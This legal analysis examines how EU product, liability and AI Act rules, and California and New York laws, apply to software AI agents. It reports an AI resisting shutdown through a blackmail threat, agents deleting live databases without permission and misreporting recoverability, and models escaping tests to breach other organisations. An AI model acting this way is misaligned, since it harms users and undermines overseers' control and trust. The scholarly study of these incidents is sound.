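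### Safety duties before the sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, requires companies to sell only safe consumer products. It defines a product as "any item" meant for consumers or likely to be used by them, whether or not it connects to other items. The definition does not mention software, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it covers an app that comes without a device.

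The words "any item" favour including software sold without a device, as does the regulation's purpose of filling gaps between more specific laws. The preamble also discusses hacking, software updates and the effect of connected products on children's mental health. But it describes "non-embedded items" that influence how another item works as a possible risk to the safety of a product, which suggests that an app is a danger to products rather than a product itself. Its examples of characteristics to assess are physical, mechanical and chemical. A year later the same legislators named software expressly in the liability directive. This could mean that they left it out of the regulation on purpose, but the directive's preamble presents the wording as a clarification "in the interest of legal certainty". Including software fits the regulation's purpose better, but developers cannot be sure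 that courts will agree.

Even on the wider reading, the regulation would not cover the warehouse's purchasing agent unless consumers were likely to use it too. It would more likely cover a shopping agent for households. The company selling that agent under its own name would count as its manufacturer and would have to analyse its risks and, like a machine manufacturer, put safe design before warnings. A company that later changed the agent substantially would take on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, but a consumer who did so would not. Whether a product is dangerous under the regulation depends on its effect on health and safety, so overspending on groceries would not by itself make an agent dangerous.

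The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements", which it defines to include software that a company places on the market separately. Manufacturers must meet cybersecurity requirements when they design, develop and produce these products, as well as further requirements on vulnerabilities. The Act shows that legislators can write product law that doesn't depend on moving parts or danger zones, because it addresses weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

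If the warehouse installed the purchasing agent on its own computers, the Act would be relevant to whether an outsider could steal the agent's credentials, and might be relevant to whether hidden text in an invoice could redirect the agent's payments. It would not help if the agent confused cartons with single rolls, because that error doesn't involve an attack. The Act could also affect liability for injuries, because courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective.

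### How American courts decide

American courts have more freedom than European ones to decide what a product is. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of the law from 1998, advises them to consider the policies behind strict liability when the definition gives no clear answer. Sharkey describes how several courts have done this by considering whether the item was mass-produced. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, because the seller marketed them to a small group. An Ohio court reached the same conclusion about a one-off swimming pool. But a federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products, because every buyer received the same chart.

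Under this approach, off-the-shelf software is a product and custom software is a service. Sharkey thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resemble off-the-shelf products, whereas an agent trained on one law firm's work to imitate its style may be closer to a service. The purchasing agent falls between these because its model is the same for every customer, but the warehouse's instructions, stock data and accounts determine much of what it does.

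Before Sharkey wrote, courts had disagreed about whether product liability law covers social media. A California state court refused to treat the platforms as products, because each user had a different experience and product liability assumed "a static thing". A federal court in California examined individual features, such as endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time, and allowed product claims because it found the features similar enough to tangible products. Sharkey criticises both courts for relying on tangibility.

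She would rather ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app was dangerous because it required drivers to look away from the road. The Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk. This test is attractive for cases involving software agents, but it doesn't always identify one party. The developer can protect every customer by training the agent better, but only the warehouse operator knows that the fence is open for repairs this week.

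Even if an agent is a product, the injured person may not benefit from strict liability. Most American courts apply it fully only to manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. For a design defect, they usually weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and some require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that most harmful AI outputs originate in training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. The injured person then has to prove something close to carelessness.

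Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be strictly liable for it. This would strengthen their incentive to be careful, but it stretches the concept of a manufacturing defect. An expert can compare a cracked bottle with thousands of sound ones, but every copy of a badly trained model has the same fault, so there is no sound copy to compare it with.

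### Is an agent's conduct a product or a service?

*The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) summarises the disagreement among scholars. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn argues that product liability does not suit some "thinking algorithms", such as those that select their own information or have to decide in real time. Kostina Prifti classifies AI systems as services because they depend on complex, skilled processes whose results vary. Others think the answer depends on how a company deploys and uses the system.

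Herbosch takes the opposite view, arguing that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people commonly assume, because their developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards. Developers are also best placed to find defects and can include the cost of safety in the price. But he would hold users responsible too when they understand the risks. If the warehouse knew that an agent ignored people near the arm and connected it anyway, blaming only the developer would make little sense.

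Negligence law already provides a way to judge such a user. Under the Learned Hand test, which American courts use, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes near costs $2,000 a year and would prevent an injury that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $100,000. The expected harm is $5,000, so the warehouse should have bought the sensor.

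The formula is harder to apply to the developer, because outsiders seldom know how likely a given failure was or what it would have cost to prevent. Causation is also hard to prove, since a carefully trained agent might have made the same mistake. Herbosch proposes borrowing from medical malpractice law, where a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If there was a 30% probability that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, the victim would receive 30% of the loss. The EU considered but did not adopt a presumption that a proven fault had caused the harm. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

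The case for classifying agents as services is stronger for judging their conduct than for deciding who should pay for the injuries they cause. Courts spared professionals from strict liability because professionals exercised individual judgement for particular clients. A developer that sells one agent to thousands of businesses, by contrast, can test it before release, correct it for everyone at once and spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. These reasons for making the developer pay hold even though an agent's results vary.

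Variation in an agent's behaviour makes defects harder to recognise. An agent may complete thousands of tasks safely and then injure someone on the next, with no change to its code. A court could compare its record with that of a competent person or of rival agents, but would have to decide how many mistakes are too many. Australian law has defined software as goods since 2010, and courts there have confirmed that its form does not matter. Nguyen nevertheless thinks that Australia should rebuild its test for defects, which asks what safety the public can generally expect, because defects in AI systems have distinctive characteristics. Herbosch expects that, as agents become more capable, the law may need to focus more on their own behaviour as well as on the people responsible for them.

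## How far does the EU AI Act cover software agents?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require an AI system to have a body. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". "Machine-based" means only that the system runs on a computer. The purchasing agent meets the definition because it works out from stock levels and prices what to order, and its orders change records in the supplier's system. Nannini and colleagues conclude that AI agents satisfy every element of the definition.

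Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself, because the Act's duties depend on risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the job it does.

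### The same agent in different jobs

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys. The purchasing agent is neither a product covered by any Annex I law nor a component of one.

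Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in the Act's own Annex III (unrelated to the machinery annex of the same number). They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Buying packaging film is not in any of them. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that reads invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

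If the warehouse asks the same agent to shortlist job applications, the agent becomes high-risk, because Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. This is so even though the model, the surrounding code and the supplier are unchanged. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. An agent that ranks applicants by their personal qualities would be profiling them.

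| Job | Relevant entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buys film and pays invoices | None | Not high-risk |
| Tells the night shift where to stack film | None, since it doesn't choose workers by their behaviour or traits | Not high-risk |
| Gives extra shifts to the fastest workers | Allocating tasks by individual behaviour | High-risk |
| Screens job applicants | Recruitment | High-risk |
| Checks whether private customers can afford credit | Creditworthiness of individuals | High-risk |
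| Stops the robot arm when someone comes near | Safety component of a machine | High-risk if the machine needs outside assessment, with duties due to come through machinery law |

The Act therefore attaches fewer duties to an agent that can empty the company's account than to one that can only sort CVs. This follows from the Act's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk category covers only systems that pose a significant risk to health and safety or could harm fundamental rights. Sorting CVs can meet that test because an unfair rejection may be discrimination, whereas buying too much film only wastes money. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight areas and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it could not add corporate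 purchasing.

Whether the purchasing agent counts as high-risk also depends on how its supplier describes it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. A supplier offering "an agent for all your office work" could have a high-risk system even if the warehouse used it only to buy film. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

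According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general-purpose agents can either exclude sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. Exclusion is cheaper, so many will probably choose it. If the warehouse uses the agent to screen applicants anyway, it will become the provider under Article 25 once that article applies to such uses, on 2 December 2027. The original supplier will then have to help the warehouse with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If it did state this, the warehouse could be responsible for the conformity of an agent that it cannot inspect.

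A few duties apply even to systems outside the high-risk category. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. This would help a supplier's sales representative who negotiates with the purchasing agent by email, unless the use of AI was already obvious. It would not stop the agent from paying the forged invoice, because the payment doesn't depend on anyone mistaking the agent for a person.

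### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its most important change for physical machines was to move the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to those in Section B. The Machinery Regulation's AI requirements will therefore come through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators give it. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

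The argument for the move was that it would avoid duplicate assessments. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Its manufacturer might have had to assess it under the AI Act, then assess the complete machine, including the vision system, under machinery law. Industry's complaint about paperwork was fair, but the Act already partly addressed it. The preamble to the amending regulation lists three articles of the Act that let companies fit AI risks into the risk and quality management they already do for other product laws.

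Trade unions have grounds to object that workers could lose protection in the transfer. The Commission must carry over the design requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign competent people to oversee it. Adding requirements to the machinery annex would not easily replace these duties, because the annex covers how manufacturers build machines, not how employers use them. Eurogip describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but notes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

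The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The definition covers components meant to protect people or property and components whose failure endangers them. The new Article 6(1a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation and performance. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by describing an agent that controls a robot arm as "automation" if the agent's failure would endanger people.

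Article 6(1b) does not mention property, however, so a component that only saves electricity, and whose failure would spoil stored goods without endangering anyone, may now fall outside the Act's definition of a safety component. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, this definition is independent of those in other product laws, so the same program could be a safety component under machinery law but not under the AI Act.

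Article 6(1) does not cover the purchasing agent that sent a worker into the aisle beside the arm. The agent's mistake endangered him, which might seem to be enough under Article 6(1b) read alone, but Article 6(1) still requires the component to belong to a regulated product. The agent only sent a message and is not part of any product.

Even the agent that screens applicants has no high-risk duties yet. The legislators postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. They did so partly because standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on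 the rest.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a screening agent in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards. This rule suits a machine that leaves the factory in a fixed form better than an agent whose supplier replaces the language model every few months. Replacing the language model would often be a significant change, but the supplier of a hosted agent could argue that it only updated a component.

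The amending regulation expressly mentions agents once. Independent bodies that assess AI systems must state which types they are competent to assess, and one of the codes they use covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The code doesn't define the term or create any duties for agents.

### Oversight and the stop button

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

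These requirements work well for a system that makes recommendations. If the screening agent produces a shortlist, a manager can reject the list before any applicant hears about it. If the agent also sends the rejection letters, the manager has no chance to step in first. Stopping it after 200 letters spares the remaining applicants, and the agent may well be safe to leave switched off, but someone still has to find the 200 people already rejected and write to them again.

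An agent can also work against the person trying to stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. When the emails revealed that managers planned to shut the agent down, it reasoned that it could not pursue its goal offline and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that a stop function can fail because the agent pressures the person who operates it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears unsuited to systems meant to work largely without people.

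Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful, because they would place the controls outside the language model. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them, and ordinary software can enforce that limit whatever the model produces. They also suggest sorting an agent's actions by field of work, business process and type of decision. Each type would have a risk rating, which the control software would combine with live information, such as the model's confidence and whom the action affected, to decide whether to ask a person.

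For the screening agent, this could mean scheduling interviews automatically but needing a manager's approval for every rejection. The fixed permissions are the more dependable part of the proposal. A model's confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right, and a manager approving hundreds of rejections may stop reading them.

None of these oversight duties applies to the purchasing agent as long as it only buys things. The Act does not require the agent's supplier to provide a stop button or its owner to have anyone watch it.

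### Duties on the model underneath

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Most agents use such a model. The company that trained it must supply technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply whatever job the agent does, so the company that trained the purchasing agent's model has them too.

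Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders.

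In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it requires every provider to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must test the model as part of a larger system with tools, for example by letting it pursue a goal over many steps, instead of only asking it single questions. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the model.

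In some ways these duties fit agents better than the high-risk rules do, because they concern what a model can do rather than what its seller calls it. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes significant effects on the EU market, so economic damage can count. But the damage must be able to spread on a large scale and stem from the model's advanced capabilities. A weakness that let criminals direct thousands of companies' payments might qualify, but one warehouse's forged invoice would not.

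The duties also fall on the model's developer, which knows little about the warehouse, and seldom on the company that builds the agent. Under Commission guidelines described by Nannini and colleagues, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, far more than most agent developers use. The guidelines are not binding, and critics consider the threshold too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

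Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand information and access, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Incidents that the office might investigate had already occurred by then. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a test in which one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies, partly by guessing credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents.

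A machine being tested can injure only people nearby, but an AI model can affect outside companies before anyone sells it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's powers extend to unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is hard to interpret for such models because it is product legislation, with key concepts such as "placing on the market". The Commission replied that the duties to manage systemic risk run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. That reading better serves the purpose of preventing loss of control, but no court has confirmed it.

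The Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. He also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

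### A product that doesn't stay the same

Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to three assumptions behind the Act: that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that separate, identifiable people are responsible for each part. A program that detects tumours in scans fits these assumptions reasonably well. An agent may not, because its owner can connect it to new tools, it adapts to what it finds, and its behaviour depends on choices by the model's developer, the agent's supplier and the customer.

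They find the same problem in the Act's performance requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent in their performance. One can measure an image classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Robustness, meaning resilience to errors and unexpected conditions, is closer to what users need, but developers find it hard to achieve in agents.

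Nannini and colleagues share the concern about change, and argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. An assessment describes the agent at the time it was assessed, so a provider that cannot trace later changes cannot tell whether the agent needs a new assessment. This conclusion is harsh for suppliers of screening agents, but it follows from the Act's requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its life.

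The proposed remedy is for every supplier to begin with a full list of its agent's actions, connections and affected people. Each entry points to a body of law. Data protection law applies to the purchasing agent because it reads suppliers' emails, which contain personal data, and payment law applies because it makes payments. The list would also show that the agent's messages can send people near a moving arm, which the description "purchasing software" would leave out.

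This is a better starting point than asking what kind of thing the agent is, but someone has to update the list whenever the warehouse gives the agent another password, and the supplier may not know about the change. The list can also show only which existing laws apply, so listing an action doesn't create a duty to prevent a loss if no law already requires it.

### Is a technology-neutral law enough?

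In response to calls for special rules, the Commission says the Act's definitions are already "sufficient to cover AI agents", so its rules on AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. It adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary". According to Uuk, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, were still discussing AI agents as one possible subject for future work when they met on 16 November 2026. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are more useful in practice, because they settle how to treat an agent that its supplier advertises for every purpose.

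There is a good case for neutrality, because a definition of "agent" would soon become outdated and suppliers could redesign or rename their products to avoid it. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also avoids the main defect of the machinery definitions, since it doesn't require a moving part. Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category for agents as deliberate and think the existing framework addresses the risks in principle.

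The Act is neutral about technology, but its heavier duties apply only to listed products and uses, which the legislators chose mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Adding the word "agent" to the definitions would not bring the purchasing agent under those duties, because its job would still be missing from the list. That omission can be defended for the warehouse's own losses. A business that gives an agent access to its bank account can set a spending limit, so the EU need not require a conformity assessment to protect it from a bad bargain.

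That defence does not work for the worker whom the agent sent into the aisle beside the robot arm. The Act aims to prevent injuries like his, and he had no say in how the warehouse set up its agent. Yet the agent was neither part of the machine nor doing a job on the Act's high-risk list, so the high-risk rules did not require its supplier to consider what might happen when people followed its instructions.

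## Do the losses that agents cause count as harm in law?

When a robot arm hits a worker, every safety law recognises the injury as harm. In the best-documented incidents involving software agents, nobody was hurt, but the agents deleted data, sold goods too cheaply or entered other companies' computers.

### What agents have done so far

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run programs from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent still wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July and lists SaaStr as the party harmed, though its lasting loss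 was probably small. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, suffered a worse deletion on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, in a post quoted by Cape Argus (2026), that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had erased the company's live database and its backups. It did so in nine seconds, with a single API call to Railway, the hosting company. The agent had hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, and that three months of reservations were missing until Crane announced the following Monday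 that he had recovered the data. In the meantime, TechRound reports, staff could not match people who came to collect cars with their bookings. The financial cost is unclear, and PocketOS, the rental firms and the drivers would each have borne part of it.

Anthropic's shop-running agent lost less, but its losses are easier to count. In the first trial, in spring 2025, its net worth fell from about $1,000 to about $770, according to Inc. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes the steepest drop to the agent's loss-making trade in metal cubes. For a time the agent also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, which put their money at risk as well as its owner's. Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says loss-making weeks had largely ended by December. By then the agent could see what its stock had cost and had to check prices before quoting them. But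 it was also ready to sign a $260 contract fixing the price of onions for January, a type of deal US law has banned since 1958, until an employee stepped in. Gardhouse and colleagues rightly call the sums trivial, including the $1,000 or more lost at the Wall Street Journal, but the agent controlled only a small shop.

In 2026 agents also affected organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this step as an investigation.

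Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. She cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it would not compensate the organisations that the agents entered.

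The fifth case is invented. The warehouse's purchasing agent spends €60,000 on stretch film that nobody wanted. The supplier delivers exactly what the agent ordered and will not take it back. The example assumes that the orders bind the warehouse.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that would probably list this one too. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry, gives financial loss as the reason for including the shop. Another entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), cites harm to the company's operations and customers. The OECD says the entries do not represent its official views. Legislators have mostly chosen narrower definitions.

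### Definitions of harm in European law

The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard only in terms of injury and damage to health, so its safety requirements do not address the harm in any of the five cases. The General Product Safety Regulation is a little wider. It protects consumers' health and safety, and its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. A household agent that manipulated or frightened its user could therefore count as dangerous. However, a driver's annoyance at a missing booking is hardly a risk to mental health, and a company's losses are not damage to health.

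Article 6 of the new Product Liability Directive lists the damage for which people can claim compensation:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the warehouse, SaaStr and PocketOS could not use it even if they had lost the kind of data it covers.

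The entry on data is new, and it helps some victims of software agents. If an agent tidying a home computer deletes the family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of restoring them. If a free backup exists, she probably has no loss to claim for. The rule is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop used for both work and private purposes is covered, because the law excludes only objects used exclusively for work. According to the preamble, a file used for both is not covered, because legislators feared too many lawsuits.

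The directive does cover financial loss when it results from one of the listed types of damage. A worker who breaks a wrist can claim lost wages as well as medical costs. But according to the preamble, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. If an agent's bad purchase ruined a self-employed courier financially, he could claim nothing under the directive, though he might have a claim under national law.

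The AI Act uses its definition of harm mainly to decide what companies must report. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
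- serious harm to property or the environment.

Property might include a company's database, but the Act does not define the word. A purchase that goes wrong does not obviously harm any property. The warehouse has less money and more film, and the film is undamaged. Oddly, under the entry on fundamental rights, losing a list of executives' names could be a serious incident when wasting €60,000 is not. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the duty to keep personal data secure covers accidental deletion as well as leaks.

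The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. A signatory could hardly argue that the intrusions of 2026 were irrelevant merely because nobody was hurt, although the dispute about tests and research would remain.

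### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in "death or bodily injury";
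- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes "death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a developer lost control of a model and it only damaged other companies' systems, the third part would not apply. Financial damage can count under the second part, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property may be intangible, so money in a bank account probably qualifies, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

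Besides meeting the $1 billion threshold, the harm must come from one of three kinds of conduct: expert help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of its developer's or user's control. Suppose a faulty update made 20,000 purchasing agents each waste $60,000 on the same morning, for a total of $1.2 billion. Even if a court treated this as one incident, the law would probably not cover it, because mistakes in ordering film are neither cyberattacks nor thefts.

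New York's legislature passed a broader law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its threshold for "critical harm" was the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property", which expressly mentions money. The Act also required developers to report, within 72 hours, some events that had not yet hurt anyone. A "safety incident" could be a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

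The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but largely adopts California's definitions, including the threshold of more than 50 people and the requirement of death or bodily injury when a developer loses control of a model. These definitions considerably narrow the Act's coverage of software agents. An agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company has done something nobody asked for, and arguably shows that a worse intrusion is possible. The original wording would probably have required the developer to report this. The amended wording requires a report only if the intrusion also involved deception of the fourth kind or catastrophic harm.

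The table compares the five cases with these definitions by the type and size of the loss and, for the American laws, the conduct that caused it. It does not show whether each law covers the agent and its supplier.

| Harm that the law counts | Replit deletion | PocketOS deletion | Shop agent's losses | Test intrusions, 2026 | €60,000 of unwanted film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation: injury or damage to health | No | No | No | No | No |
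| General Product Safety Regulation: consumers' health and safety, including mental health | No | No | No | No | No |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 6 | No: business data | No: business data | No: only money | No, unless private data were destroyed | No: only money |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Arguable: personal data | Arguable: personal data, perhaps property | No | Arguable: personal data, perhaps property | Very doubtful: nothing damaged |
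| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | No | No | No | Only if the model deceived its developer | No |
| RAISE as passed | Doubtful: little sign of a wider danger | Doubtful, for the same reason | No | Probably yes | No |

### Pure economic loss

Lawyers distinguish money lost because of an injury or damaged property from money lost in any other way. An English case from 1972, *Spartan Steel v Martin*, shows how small the difference can be. Workmen digging up a road cut the cable that supplied electricity to a steel factory. The metal then in the furnace lost £368 of its value, and the factory lost £400 of profit on it. The factory also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches it could have melted during the power cut.

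The court awarded the £368 and the £400 but not the £1,767. The same careless act had caused all three losses, and the contractor could have foreseen them all. But the first was damage to property and the second followed directly from it. The third was pure economic loss, because it would have been the same if the furnace had been empty.

Most American states have a similar principle, called the economic loss rule. It limits claims in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs outside contracts, and courts apply it to two types of case. One involves products that don't work as well as their buyers expected. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines of several ships broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the manufacturer in tort, because a product's failure to work properly is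 a matter for contracts and warranties. The purchasing agent fits this pattern well because it did its job badly, so the warehouse would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

The other type concerns strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local shops sued the gas company for the customers they had lost. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims in 2019 because the shops had suffered no injury or property damage. A driver who missed an appointment because PocketOS lost his booking would face the same objection if he sued the company behind the coding agent.

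A lot therefore depends on whether deleted data are property. PocketOS's lost income resembles the £400 in the steel case if they are, and the £1,767 if they are not. American courts have disagreed about this, often in disputes over insurance policies that cover "physical" damage. The distinction works less well for a database than for a furnace, because PocketOS's customers were without their records that weekend whether or not the records count as property.

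Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, complains that the debate concentrates on fields such as self-driving cars and medicine, and therefore mainly on physical harm, although such fields account for a small fraction of AI use. Because of the economic loss rule, a proposal that works well for self-driving cars may do nothing for the victim of a software agent, however strict the liability it imposes.

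### Why courts exclude it

Courts worry most about the number of claims, because a financial loss can pass from one business to the next. PocketOS's outage affected rental firms and then their customers, some of whom may have missed flights or meetings and let other people down. In a 1931 case about accountants who had certified a false balance sheet, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Such a risk is very hard for an insurer to price.

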